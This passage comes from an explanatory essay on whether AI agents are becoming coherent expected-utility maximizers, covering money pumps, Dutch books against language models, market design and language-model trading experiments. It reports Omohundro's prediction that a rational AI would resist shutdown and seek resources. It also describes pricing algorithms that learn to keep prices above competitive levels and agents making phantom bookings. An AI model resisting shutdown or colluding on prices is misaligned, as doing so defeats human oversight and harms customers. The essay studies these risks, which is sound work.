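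Tsvilodub and colleagues conclude that the model is not fully a Bayesian decision maker. Its main weakness seems to be its beliefs. When the researchers put the model's estimated beliefs into the expected-utility formula, agreement with the program rose only from 84% to 86%, so the model was already using its beliefs almost as well as it could.

Training for accuracy can also improve coherence. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3 8B on about 52,000 forecasting questions that language models had written from news articles. They rewarded correct answers and well-judged probabilities, not consistency, but the training also made the model's long-term predictions much more consistent. According to Andrews, it reduced violations that a bettor could exploit as well. Developers may therefore be able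 to make models more coherent without using any axioms.

### Better forecasts and fewer exploitable agents

Andrews and Sarkar found that the more coherent of their 15 models also tended to make more accurate forecasts, with a rank correlation of 0.91. This doesn't show that coherence causes accuracy, since more capable models may be better at both. But there is a mathematical reason to expect some benefit from coherence. If a model gives rain a probability of 0.6 and no rain a probability of 0.6, its total squared error is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 whether or not it rains. Changing both forecasts to 0.5 lowers the total to 0.5 in either case. Dragonevskiy, extending an earlier result, proves that moving incoherent forecasts to the nearest coherent probabilities always reduces the total.

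The guarantee doesn't cover each forecast separately. If it rains, lowering the forecast of rain from 0.6 to 0.5 makes that forecast worse. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) describes an attempt to correct a model's forecasts so that nobody could profit from one kind of inconsistency. The corrections reduced that inconsistency but did not reliably improve accuracy or other kinds of consistency.

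The case for protecting agents from exploitation is simpler. Researchers have already built Dutch books and money pumps against language models, and an agent that trades for its owner could lose money to them. But coherence wouldn't protect it from every bad deal. Varian's selling agent followed its rule perfectly and still got its owner a poor price.

The penalties also work where nobody can check accuracy yet. Andrews and Sarkar used theirs on forecasts of stock returns up to ten years ahead. Andrews adds that once a model passes the tests, researchers could work out which beliefs and utility functions fit its choices. That might help them notice bad aims.

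### What success would mean

If training reduced the penalties to zero, even on unfamiliar problems, expected-utility theory would describe the model well because developers had trained the model to fit the theory. This would be a clear case of Barnesian performativity, in which using a theory makes the world more like the theory's description of it.

Coherence wouldn't make the model's aims good, and making an agent that defrauds customers more consistent might only make it better at fraud. Andrews therefore recommends using the penalties alongside other training, not instead of it.

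Developers would also have to decide where to demand consistency. Andrews suggests giving the model a fixed role for each set of questions, such as weather forecaster, and testing it only within that role, since it isn't clear that answers given in different roles should agree.

The choice of axioms is also a design decision, most obviously when the probabilities are unknown. Suppose a model's evidence shows only that the probability of a flood is between 0.1 and 0.4. If the model followed maxmin expected utility, an alternative to expected utility, it would evaluate each option using the probability in that range that is worst for that option. If its utility were proportional to money, it would pay up to 1 for a ticket that pays 10 if there is a flood, and up to 6 for a ticket that pays 10 if there isn't. No single probability fits both prices, because they would then add up to 10.

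A training penalty based on expected utility would penalize this caution, but one based on maxmin expected utility would not. The caution wouldn't make the model exploitable, provided the model also refused to sell the tickets for less than 4 and 9. Anyone who sold it both tickets would collect 7 and owe 10, and anyone who bought both would pay 13 to receive 10. Developers could therefore protect an agent from Dutch books of this kind without training it to act as if it knew the odds.

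## Would capable agents become rational actors in any case?

Developers may not need to train AI systems to be coherent. A rival explanation is that capable agents come to resemble the rational actor whatever their designers believe, because incoherence puts an agent at a disadvantage. If so, the fourth premise of the performativity argument is false, because AI systems would have fitted the rational-agent model about as well even if designers had used a different model.

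### Money pumps

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each time strongly enough to pay a dollar for the swap. It starts with A and $100. It pays a trader a dollar to swap A for C, another to swap C for B, and a third to swap B for A. It owns A again but has only $97, and after 33 such rounds it has $1. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson defends each axiom of expected utility with arguments of this kind.

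Circular preferences can harm an agent even when no trader exploits them. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro describes someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. This person could drive around forever, wasting time and energy.

### Omohundro's prediction

Omohundro used such examples to predict how advanced AI would behave. *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) argues that a system with almost any goal has a reason to improve itself, because an improvement helps it for the rest of its existence. But a careless change could alter its goals, so it also has a reason to work out exactly what they are and express them as a utility function. It will also look for flaws in its decision-making that could waste its resources. According to Omohundro, a system that removes all such flaws behaves like a rational economic agent.

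Markets and natural selection punish only the kinds of irrationality that competitors already exploit. Omohundro thinks this is why people behave rationally in familiar situations and badly in new ones. A system that can inspect its own code could fix weaknesses that nobody has exploited yet.

In an earlier talk, *Self-Improving AI and Designing 2030* (2007), Omohundro said that the theory of rational choice describes people poorly but would describe AI systems extremely well. Parkes and Wellman made the comparison more cautiously eight years later, basing it on what AI researchers were trying to build. Omohundro's version applies to both neural networks and theorem provers, whatever their builders intended.

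Omohundro's prediction has limits, because a system would remove a flaw only if the fix didn't take too many resources. Omohundro calls limited computing power the central practical problem. Omohundro also urged designers to give their systems explicit utility functions from the start, because otherwise the systems would choose their own. Designers who took this advice would help make the prediction come true even if self-improvement never had the effect Omohundro expected.

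### Markets that remove irrational traders

Milton Friedman made a similar argument about markets. *Fundamental and Real-World Challenges in Economics* (Helbing and Balietti, 2010) summarizes it as the claim that irrational agents lose money and rational ones drive them out of the market. The argument doesn't require anyone in the market to understand why this happens, or any agent to improve itself.

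But markets select for wealth, and a rational agent can lose all of its money. Suppose agents can bet repeatedly on a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. Heads doubles the stake, and tails loses it. A risk-neutral agent that maximizes its expected wealth bets everything on every toss, because each dollar it stakes returns $1.20 on average. After ten tosses, its average wealth is about 6.2 times what it started with. That average comes entirely from the 0.6% of cases in which it wins every toss, since it has nothing left in the others.

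An agent with logarithmic utility would bet a fifth of its money on each toss, and its wealth would typically grow by about 2% per toss. An agent that had no utility function and followed the rule "always bet a fifth" would do just as well. This market would therefore ruin nearly all of the risk-neutral maximizers and keep the rule-followers. The example runs against an idea considered in *Weird Things About Money*, that markets favor risk-neutral agents because such agents can profit from everyone else's attitudes to risk.

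Selection among human traders also seems to be slow. Helbing and Balietti point out that most methods used in financial trading, such as forecasting prices from patterns in past prices, don't fit the rational-agent model well. They add that even a supercomputer can't solve some optimization problems in time, so the traders who win may be those with the best shortcuts.

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, identifies three ways the disadvantages of incoherence could make AI systems more coherent. An agent might reform itself, as Omohundro expects; its makers might build or select more coherent systems; or coherent agents might outcompete incoherent ones, as Friedman's argument implies. Grace doesn't claim to know how strong these pressures are. Humans are still incoherent after hundreds of thousands of years, although machines may change faster because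 people can redesign them.

### Who exploits incoherent AI systems?

An agent loses money to a money pump only if someone operates it. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz quotes David Lewis's remark that "there aren't so many sneaky Dutchmen around". Schwarz suggests that incoherent beliefs are still a defect, because someone with the same beliefs who cared only about money would be certain to lose if offered the right bets. That may show that incoherence is irrational, but only actual losses can push an agent to change.

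Andrews reports that Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper built such traps for language models in *Dutch Books and Money Pumps* (2025), using the models' incoherent probabilities to construct Dutch books and their intransitive preferences to construct money pumps. The researchers also reduced the violations by correcting the models' answers afterwards. An owner could therefore protect an agent without making the underlying model more rational.

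*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) describes a search for Dutch books based on three kinds of mistake. A model might give different probabilities to the same event when it is described in two ways, rate a narrow event as more likely than a broader one that includes it, or give probabilities that don't add up correctly. The paper treats the existence of a Dutch book as a yes-or-no matter, since a bettor can multiply any sure gain by raising the stakes.

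In practice, the size of the gain matters because owners can limit the stakes. For the most coherent model that Andrews and Sarkar tested, the sure gain was about 21 cents per $100 staked, which trading costs could easily wipe out. Nobody could collect even that, because the models' forecasts weren't offers to trade.

The results also suggest that customers who want accurate forecasts would put only weak pressure on models to be coherent. The more coherent models tended to be only slightly more accurate. Average squared forecasting errors ranged from 0.197 to 0.216, while the sure gain varied by a factor of almost 100.

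The most coherent model became less coherent when Andrews and Sarkar gave it more information (the company's name and a news headline) and when they asked it broader questions, about combinations of events involving two stocks. An agent with a wide-ranging job might therefore give exploiters more opportunities than one with a narrow job.

*LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* argues that any system that works by predicting the next word is bound to have incoherent probabilities and intransitive preferences, so someone could always exploit it. If this is right, language models can't reach Omohundro's endpoint without a change of architecture. But the remaining inconsistency may be too small for anyone to profit from.

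### Planning ahead

An agent might also avoid the pump by anticipating the trader's offers. If the agent with circular preferences knows about all three swaps, it can see that giving up C for B would eventually leave it with A and $97. It would rather keep C and $99, so it stops after the first swap.

Gustafsson replies that other money pumps work on agents that look ahead. We can build one from the same preferences. The agent again owns A and has $100. If the agent pays a dollar now, the trader will leave. Otherwise the trader will offer a free swap of A for B and, if the agent refuses, a free swap of A for C.

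The agent reasons backwards from the last step, where it would accept C because it prefers C to A. When offered B, it would therefore in effect be choosing between B and C, and it would take B. It prefers A to B by more than a dollar, so it pays the trader a dollar to leave, even though it could have kept both A and the dollar by refusing every offer.

An agent with circular preferences could escape this pump by deciding in advance to refuse every offer and sticking to that plan. But at the last step it would have to turn down an option it preferred to the one it had. Gustafsson argues that such resoluteness runs into problems once its defenders spell it out in detail.

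### Preferences with gaps

AI safety researchers had often said that mathematical theorems proved that agents must maximize expected utility or else risk losing things they value. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) went through the theorems they cited and found that none proved this. An agent can avoid losses much more easily if it doesn't rank some options.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem states which preferences can be represented by expected utility, but it isn't about exploitation. Dutch book arguments are about exploitation, but they constrain beliefs rather than preferences. The complete class theorem does show that agents who don't maximize expected utility choose policies that are worse than some alternative, but it assumes that their preferences are already complete and transitive.

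Thornley's main target is completeness. Someone may be unable to say whether they would rather have a Fabergé egg or their long-lost wedding album. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer the egg. If they still have no preference, they have what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and no utility function can represent their preferences.

Omohundro defended completeness by pointing out that a system might have to choose between any two outcomes. Thornley replies that an agent with a gap in its preferences can choose between two outcomes without ranking them.

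Gaps in an agent's preferences seem to make it exploitable. Suppose the agent owns the egg and a dollar. It swaps them for the album, since it doesn't prefer either, and then swaps the album for the egg alone, losing a dollar for nothing. But it could avoid this with a policy of never choosing anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down. It likes the egg alone less than the egg with a dollar, so it would keep the album.

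This policy prevents the loss without making the agent act against its preferences. Thornley proves this for agents that know what offers are coming and can reason backwards from them. An agent that can always keep what it has doesn't need this foresight, because if its strict preferences are transitive, any offer it strictly prefers to its current holding is also at least as acceptable as everything it has turned down.

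It does need a memory, which could be a problem for language models. Many of them handle each conversation separately, so a trader could make the first swap in one conversation and the second in another. The model's owner would have to keep a shared record of its trades.

In the discussion below the essay, a commenter responded with a small theorem showing that if an agent puts a price on every possible swap and nobody can pump money from it, its preferences aren't circular. Thornley accepted the theorem but noted that it rules out only cycles, and the commenter acknowledged that it assumes completeness. They agreed about the mathematics but still disagreed about whether earlier writers had made a serious mistake.

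The risk of losing money through incoherent choices gives agents a reason to avoid circular preferences, but a much weaker reason to rank every option. An agent that leaves some options unranked can still guard against such losses, even though it isn't the rational actor of economic theory.

Agents that dislike unknown odds may be worse off. Maxmin expected utility can protect an agent from simple Dutch books. But Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money Pumps for Agents Who Are Ambiguity Averse or Ambiguity Seeking*, argue that under very general conditions a sequence of choices can still lead such an agent to give something up for nothing. As with other money pumps, this puts real agents under pressure to change only if they face such sequences.

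### Coherence without a large goal

Omohundro also predicted that rational machines would resist being switched off and try to acquire resources. His example was a chess robot whose utility is the number of games it wins in the future. If someone turns it off, it wins no more games, so it has a reason to stop them.

Whether a robot seeks money or a longer life depends on what it wants as well as on its coherence. A robot that cared only about its next move would be just as coherent but would have little use for either. Coherence alone doesn't rule out pointless behavior, as AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* explains, following the researcher Rohin Shah. A creature that twitches on the ground could be maximizing a utility function that ranks those twitches highest.

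Grace replies that coherence can make some behavior more likely even if it rules nothing out. In one example, an assistant buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for roughly what the original $5 membership provided.

An observer could explain this by supposing that the assistant enjoys talking to the gym's sales bot. But if it bought the membership because it weighed money and gym access inconsistently, it or its owner has a reason to fix the inconsistency. Grace expects the repaired assistant to want much the same things as before and to pursue them with less waste, and it probably wouldn't come to enjoy talking to sales bots.

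This is a good reason to expect coherence to make agents better at pursuing the goals they already have, but a weaker reason to expect an agent with modest, short-term goals to acquire a large one.

### Building systems on another model

Some researchers want to build capable systems that don't pursue goals at all. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues describe one such design from LawZero, where they work. The system would predict and explain the world without preferring any outcome. People could use it to answer scientific questions or to check whether another AI agent's plan is likely to cause harm.

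It has two main parts. A generator proposes hypotheses and explanations, and an estimator judges how probable they are. Only the estimator has to be neutral, because it checks what the generator produces.

The training text would record who said what. For example, it would state that certain people have written "The Earth is flat", which is true even though their claim is false. A model trained on such statements can learn about those people without treating their claims as true. The developers also want to keep any information about the consequences of the estimator's predictions out of its training signal, which rules out standard reinforcement learning. With that information, the estimator might learn to make predictions that bring about particular results.

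Predictions that affect the world are a problem for this design. In the earlier example of the forecast about AI agents, both 0.2 and 0.8 would have proved accurate if announced. An estimator that chose between them would be steering the outcome, even if it were optimized only for accuracy. The developers therefore want to ask it how probable an event would be under each of many possible answers it could give. The estimator would then describe how outcomes depend on forecasts without having to choose a forecast. Ensuring that its replies to these hypothetical questions are accurate is still an open problem, and the system is under development.

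The Scientist AI would be only a partial departure from the rational actor. It needs coherent probabilities, as a rational actor does, but it has no utility function to combine them with.

Tan Zhi-Xuan and co-authors question the other half more directly in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They propose that AI systems should follow norms suited to their social roles instead of maximizing anyone's preferences. A system that prepares tax returns, for example, would refuse to file a false one even if its client wanted one. If the norms allowed two ways of filling in a form, the system wouldn't need to rank them. Thornley's policy suggests that it could leave them unranked without being exploited. An economist could still describe the system with a utility function that gives forbidden actions a very low score, but nobody would have used that function to build it.

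### Pressure from customers

Even if such systems work, they may not sell, because a company would probably prefer an agent that runs the business to a predictor that answers questions about it. Predictors are also easy to turn into agents. Fornasiere and colleagues acknowledge that instruction tuning, reinforcement learning or the software around a text-prediction model can give it goals. Someone could also ask a predictor which of a thousand actions would most likely make a profit, and have a program carry it out. LawZero plans to restrict access to its system partly to prevent misuse.

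The market pressure to use profit-seeking agents depends on what customers want and what the law lets them buy, unlike the pressure of a money pump, where circular preferences waste resources whatever anyone wants, as long as someone or something sets off the cycle. A single company may have little choice if its competitors use profit-seeking agents, but governments could change the incentives for all of them by holding owners liable for what their agents do.

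Customers may also want things that have little to do with coherence. Grace describes an owner who refuses to pay $13 for a red ball, but whose AI agent buys one for $15 because it consistently values red balls more on Tuesdays. The owner has a reason to change the agent even though it is coherent. Other owners might want an agent to stop when told, or to stay polite even if it performs somewhat worse as a result.

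*Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (2025) hints that training models for customers can even reduce their coherence. Ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 generally had transitive preferences, and the only violations occurred in versions trained to chat or follow instructions. These are old models, and transitivity is only one axiom, but the result doesn't suggest that making a model more useful automatically makes it more rational.

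### Telling the explanations apart

Zhou and colleagues found higher rationality scores in larger models, and Mazeika's team found more coherent preferences in them. Greater capability could explain these results, but so could design choices, since developers also train and test newer models differently. Neither study shows what would have happened if designers had aimed for something else.

A useful experiment would be to train agents to make a profit in simulated markets without testing them on any axiom of rational choice. Only some of the markets would contain other agents that could learn to exploit circular preferences. If the trained agents became more coherent in those markets than in the rest, losses from exploitation would be the likely cause. If the improvement also carried over to unfamiliar goods, that would support the broader claim that capable agents become rational in general.

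The exploiters would have to discover money pumps for themselves. In Dragonevskiy's training runs, incoherence was a disadvantage only because the researcher had used the theory to write a penalty for it.

Omohundro's argument needs a different test. Researchers could let a model choose the training data for its successor. They would tell it to make the successor better at some practical task, without mentioning consistency. For comparison, they could train another successor on randomly chosen data of the same kind. Omohundro would expect the first successor to be more coherent than the second, including on questions unrelated to the task.

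The most informative evidence would come from systems that were not modeled on rational agents. If developers tried to build capable predictors without goals, and the predictors kept turning into utility maximizers as they grew, performativity could hardly explain it. The rational actor would look much more like a design choice if the predictors remained without goals and still became as capable as other systems.

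## Markets designed for rational machines

An AI agent may also fit the rational-agent model because of the market it works in. Good rules can make the best action so simple that an agent finds it with little reasoning. Parkes and Wellman expected AI agents to deal with one another through rules and incentives quite different from those that suit people, because designers could assume the agents were more rational. In markets with such rules, economic theory could describe machines well even if nobody had trained them to be rational.

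### Rules that make honesty pay

Suppose an agent bids for an advertising slot that is worth 10 to its owner. If the winner pays its own bid, a bid of 10 can't earn anything. The agent has to bid less, and how much less depends on what it expects its rivals to bid.

In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Suppose a slot is worth 10 to an agent. If the best rival bid is 7, the agent can bid 10, pay 7 and gain 3. A bid of 9 would have the same result, and a bid of 6 would lose the slot. If the best rival bid is 12, the agent would have to overpay by at least 2 to win. Bidding 10 is therefore never worse than any other bid, whatever the rivals do. Game theorists call this a weakly dominant strategy.

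The revelation principle extends the idea to other markets. For any set of rules and any equilibrium under them, a designer can write new rules that lead to the same outcome and under which each participant does best by reporting its preferences truthfully, as long as the others do too. The new rules apply each participant's equilibrium strategy to the preferences it reports. Suppose that in a pay-your-bid auction, two bidders each do best by bidding half of what the item is worth to them. The designer can ask both for their values and enter half of each as a bid. A bidder who values the item at 60 and reports 60 gets a bid of 30, which they would have chosen anyway. If they report 50, they get a bid of 25, which they could have made under the old rules but had no reason to.

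Parkes told Harvard SEAS that internet advertising systems put this theory into practice. Advertisers state their goals and budgets, and the search engine's algorithms work out how to meet them. Parkes thought such arrangements were rare in human societies but might become more common among AI systems.

Prices in early search advertising followed a sawtooth pattern because advertisers paid their own bids. Two bidding robots could outbid each other by a cent at a time until one dropped to a cheaper position, and the other would then cut its bid. Google's new rule charged each advertiser roughly the next bid below its own, which removed most of the incentive to keep changing bids.

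But bidding honestly isn't always best under Google's rule, because a page has several ad positions. Suppose the top position brings 100 clicks and the second brings 80, and three advertisers value a click at 10, 8 and 2. If all three bid honestly, the first advertiser pays 8 per click and gains 2 × 100 = 200. If it bids 5 instead, it gets the second position at 2 per click and gains 8 × 80 = 640. Parkes's description therefore fits a true second-price auction better than the auctions search engines adopted.

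In markets where honest bidding is the best strategy, the rules reward agents for behaving as the theory predicts. An agent that bids too low loses auctions it should have won, which gives its owner a reason to correct it. But a program with the single instruction "bid the owner's value" would do perfectly, so an agent's good fit with the theory in such a market is weak evidence of how it would behave elsewhere. The rules also account only for behavior their designers anticipated, and phone companies got around this by hiding messages in their spectrum bids.

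Some rules would work only for machines. Hadfield and Koh point out that AI agents might be able to read each other's source code before they act. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, an owner could submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If both owners submit this program, the two copies cooperate, and neither owner gains by switching because the other's copy would then defect. Cooperation becomes an equilibrium in a game where theory predicts that rational people will defect.

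### Knowing what the owner wants

An agent can report its owner's preferences truthfully only if it knows them. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Coasean Singularity?* that AI agents make it much easier to find out what people want, so that market designs "once only theoretically attractive" become practical. In one of their examples, a worker on a survey website wrote that they liked games and puzzles but refused tasks that took over 30 minutes, paid under $10 an hour or required audio recording. A language model could easily rank the available tasks from this description and reasonably infer that the worker would dislike recording video too.

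Shahidi and colleagues distinguish agents that misunderstand their owners from owners who can't fully say what they want. Better models will reduce misunderstandings, but they may not help much with wishes that owners haven't expressed. An agent could learn from its owner's past choices, but Parkes noted that this assumes people choose rationally on their own behalf.

Hadfield and Koh have a more basic worry, that an agent may optimize something its owner never intended. Truthful auctions don't prevent this, because even when the auction works as designed, an agent that misjudges what a slot is worth will truthfully bid the wrong amount.

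Small errors can matter a lot when preferences have many parts. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Annie Liang in which AI "clones" search an unlimited population of other clones to find their owners a partner. If enough characteristics matter, people do better by meeting just two people in person than by relying on even slightly inaccurate clones.

Owners might also gain by giving their agents the wrong preferences on purpose, as the owner of Varian's selling agent could. Suppose a buyer would pay up to 100 for a machine and its seller would accept as little as 60, so a sale would create a gain of 40. If the buyer tells its agent that the machine is worth only 75 and the seller tells its agent to accept no less than 85, the agents won't reach a deal. Both owners are then worse off, even though each agent maximized the utility function it was given. Hadfield and Koh call this possibility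 a "race to the bottom".

Experimental evidence on how AI agents bargain is mixed. In a standard model, two parties take turns proposing how to divide 100, and each refusal shrinks the total by 10%. The first party should offer about 47.4, because the other could get no more by refusing and making its own proposal. Hadfield and Koh cite a 2024 study in which language models' bargaining broadly matched the theory of such games, and a 2025 study that found "large disparities" in how good a deal different AI agents could get. In theory, bargainers get different results only if their patience or alternatives differ, but a customer's result may depend on which company's AI model they use.

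AI systems have also entered the job market. Shahidi and colleagues cite a large study in which job seekers had better outcomes when an AI system interviewed them than when a person did. But applying has become so easy that many firms report several times as many applications as in earlier years. Sending more applications may be rational for each applicant, but employers then have to sort through all of them.

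### Guessing how others will think

Some market rules require an agent to predict what others will do, and the agent can lose by assuming they are rational. Economists study this with a number-guessing game called the beauty contest. The name comes from John Maynard Keynes, who compared the stock market to a newspaper competition in which readers had to pick the faces other readers would find prettiest.

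Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the player closest to two thirds of the average wins. If everyone picked at random, the average would be about 50, so the best guess would be about 33. If everyone chose 33, the best guess would be 22, and so on down to 0. All players choosing 0 is an equilibrium, but someone who chooses 0 against ordinary people usually loses.

In *Strategizing with AI*, Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) had five language models play 16 versions of the game that researchers had earlier run with people. They described the opponents to each model and collected 50 answers per version. The table shows average guesses in four versions with about 18 players. The winning number is half or two thirds of the people's average guess, which one extra player would hardly change.

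| Opponents and target | People's average | Winning number | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, one half | 27.1 | 13.5 | 12.7 | 20.4 | 19.6 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| Students, two thirds | 36.7 | 24.5 | 16.2 | 22.0 | 22.2 | 14.9 | 2.8 |
| First-year economics students, two thirds | 29.3 | 19.5 | 20.6 | 26.1 | 23.7 | 23.3 | 15.9 |
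| Game theory conference, two thirds | 19.0 | 12.7 | 15.3 | 20.5 | 21.6 | 7.4 | 0.7 |

The models mostly guessed lower than people did. People guess too high on average, so a player has to guess lower than they do to win. HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists* concludes that the models often play "too smart" and lose. This is true of Llama, which guessed too low in all four versions, but Claude's average was within 3 of the winning number in three of the four, and GPT-4o's was too high in three. The models' averages were below the winning number in 11 of the 20 cases and above it in nine.

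The instructions also told each model that it had the same skills, knowledge and intelligence as its opponents. The models may therefore have been partly imitating a student or a game theorist instead of trying to beat one.

The models did worse when the game had only two players. In that version, two thirds of the average is always closer to the lower guess, so guessing 0 can never lose, whatever the opponent does, and is a weakly dominant strategy. Yet all five models guessed higher against first-year economics students than against an audience of researchers. Llama averaged 18.7 against the students and 0.9 against the researchers. Dolan (2026) reports in *Scientists reveal the alien logic of AI* that none of the models' written explanations correctly identified the dominant strategy.

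People often miss the dominant strategy too. In the original experiment, only 10% of the students and 37% of the researchers chose 0. Agents that miss it are a problem for designers who want to rely on truthful auctions, where honest bidding is also a dominant strategy. An agent that doesn't recognize this may try to outguess its rivals instead of reporting its owner's value. The models tested date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better, and a designer could also tell the agents that honest bidding is best.

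The results depend on the model and the wording. When Alekseenko and colleagues paraphrased the instructions, GPT-4o mini's average in the second version listed in the table rose from 22 to 34. *Game-theory behaviour of large language models* reports the opposite of their main finding. Its agents reasoned at most one step ahead, less than people in earlier experiments, but moved towards the equilibrium over repeated play.

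People may expect machines to be rational. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025), 72 students played a three-player version of the game for money. They guessed 29 on average against other students and 23 against ChatGPT and Claude, and the share who chose 0 rose from 4% against students to 15% against the models. Most of those who chose 0 against the models said they expected the models to reason their way to 0, or to cooperate by picking the same number so that everyone would share the prize.

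Both models had actually chosen 50. Any guess from 0 to 49 would have beaten them, so students who overestimated the models lost nothing. Believing that machines are rational had apparently moved students' choices closer to the theory, even though the belief was wrong. But the evidence is fairly weak, because every student played against people first and may have learned from doing so. When Barak and Costa-Gomes left out the session in which the comparable game against people was the very first one played, the gap between the averages fell from 6 to about 4 and was no longer statistically significant.

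### Markets made up of language models

When people trade shares in experiments, they often create bubbles, even if they know exactly what the shares are worth. In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models do the same. Each trader started with 4 shares and 100 in cash and traded for 30 periods. In each period, cash earned 5% interest and each share paid either 0.4 or 1 with equal probability, an average of 0.7. At the end, the experimenters bought back all the shares for 14 each.

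A share was worth 14 throughout, because 14 in cash would also earn 0.05 × 14 = 0.7 per period. A risk-neutral trader should buy below 14 and sell above it.

Henning and colleagues ran three markets for each of six models, with 20 copies of the same model in each market, and compared them with 19 markets of human traders. They told every model to maximize its own profit and let it write notes to itself between periods. The table gives the typical distance of the price from 14, measured as the square root of the average squared error.

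| Traders | Typical distance from 14 | What the price did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.7 | Stayed close to 14 |
| GPT-4o | 0.9 | Stayed close to 14 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.8 | Fell well below 14, then recovered |
| Mistral Large | 2.4 | Small bubble, then a fall below 14 |
| Grok-2 | 4.2 | Bubble and crash |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.1 | Kept rising, with no crash |
| People, average market | 20.7 | Large bubble |

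All six models kept prices much closer to 14 than people did. But three of them still produced some form of bubble, so the claim that language models don't reproduce human bubbles is true mainly of the bubbles' size. GPT-3.5 did worst here despite scoring almost perfectly on GARP in the budget experiments, so its consistent choices did not guarantee sensible prices.

Henning and colleagues also ran three markets in which all six models traded with one another. Prices stayed close to the share value of 14 in two of them, and the third had a noticeable bubble. The models that had priced shares best on their own didn't earn the most. Mistral Large and Gemini 1.5 Pro came first and second, and GPT-4o came fifth, though the average final portfolios ranged only from 669 to 690. A trader who knows what a share is worth can still miss the profit from buying during a bubble and selling before it bursts.

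This market was unusually favorable to the theory. The traders could calculate the value of a share with one division, and the experiment is a classic that may have been in the models' training data. Nobody can calculate the value of a real company so easily, and the models' advantage over people might shrink or disappear without a formula.

### Prices that settle too high

Agents that each pursue profit can still produce a market unlike the competitive one in textbooks. The best-known evidence is an experiment that Emilio Calvano and colleagues published in 2020, one of several on algorithmic pricing that Hadfield and Koh cite. Two simulated sellers offered competing products, and each used a simple reinforcement learning program to set its price. The programs were given no information about the market, couldn't communicate and weren't instructed to cooperate.

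Each program could choose from 15 prices. It kept a score for every price in every situation, where a situation was the pair of prices that the two sellers had charged in the previous period. Usually it chose the price with the highest score, but it sometimes picked one at random, less and less often as time went on. After each period, it updated the score of the price it had charged:

new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (profit + δ × best score in the new situation)

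Here α sets how fast the program learns, and δ sets how much weight it gives to future profit. A score includes the best score in the next situation, so the program can learn that a price brings high profit now but low profits later.

Once the programs' behavior had stabilized, they charged well above the competitive price. Their profits were typically 70% to 90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. The researchers then forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The other responded by cutting its own price, and both gradually returned to their old prices over the next several periods.

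This response keeps prices high because it makes undercutting less profitable than holding the high price. In a hypothetical market, each seller earns 18 per period when both charge the high price. A seller that undercuts earns 24 in the first period, then 9, 12 and 15 while prices recover. It makes 60 over the four periods, compared with 72 if it had kept its price high.

This result conflicts with the model of a competitive market, but not necessarily with the rational-agent model. Game theorists have long known that high prices can be an equilibrium when sellers compete repeatedly and can punish price cuts. If each program is making the best response to the other, both are behaving like rational actors, even though their customers pay more.

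Other researchers think the programs failed to learn. Hadfield and Koh cite Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin, who suggest that such programs don't experiment enough. A program might try a low price just when its rival does the same, earn little and never try that price again. It would then keep charging the high price even if undercutting had become profitable. Forcing the programs to experiment more brought prices closer to the competitive level, which supports this explanation. Such programs are not rational actors, since they overlook a better choice.

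The effect also appears beyond simple programs in a laboratory. Hadfield and Koh also cite a study in which language models reached prices above the competitive level, and evidence from German gas stations after algorithmic pricing began there in 2017. Instructions matter too, as they did for the *homo economicus* model that Lu's team trained.

Hadfield and Koh add that a company selling pricing agents might profit from making them good at keeping prices high. The stores that bought them would never have to discuss prices with each other. The seller would have built agents that maximize profit, as economic theory assumes, and this would have made the market less competitive.

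### When many agents make the same mistake

Markets can tolerate a lot of individual error if the errors are independent. Suppose 10,000 shopping agents each misjudge the value of a product by about $10. If their errors are independent, they mostly cancel out, so the average error is only about $10 / √10,000 = $0.10, and the price will still reflect what customers want. If all the agents run on the same model and make the same error, the errors don't cancel out and the average error is $10.

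Hadfield and Koh conclude that prices can stop reflecting what people want if agents share a bias, for example towards certain marketplaces, or if a third party manipulates them. But in one model they describe, agents' mistakes push prices down enough to leave consumers better off overall.

Agents built on the same model tend to be alike. In Henning and colleagues' markets, language models' trading strategies varied less than people's. Prices in the models' markets stayed stable, but all the traders there had access to the right price. In a market where no trader has that information, similar agents might all sell at once, as the portfolio insurers did in 1987.

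Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* that this problem is general. AI developers usually train a system as if the world wouldn't react to it. But the more aggressively a system exploits a pattern in past data, the sooner other people and systems adapt and the pattern disappears. In their imagined example, competing AI systems make phantom restaurant bookings to secure tables for their users. Restaurants respond by overbooking, and tables sit empty in restaurants that are officially fully booked, even though every system has done what its designers asked.

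Trivedi and colleagues support the argument with cases such as the pricing programs and the "flash crash", in which automated trading contributed to sudden instability in the stock market. They don't test how often this happens, and more capable agents might be better at anticipating such reactions. But if they are right, building each agent to maximize on its own could make the market as a whole less predictable, which would be a form of counterperformativity.

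### When a pricing model moves the price

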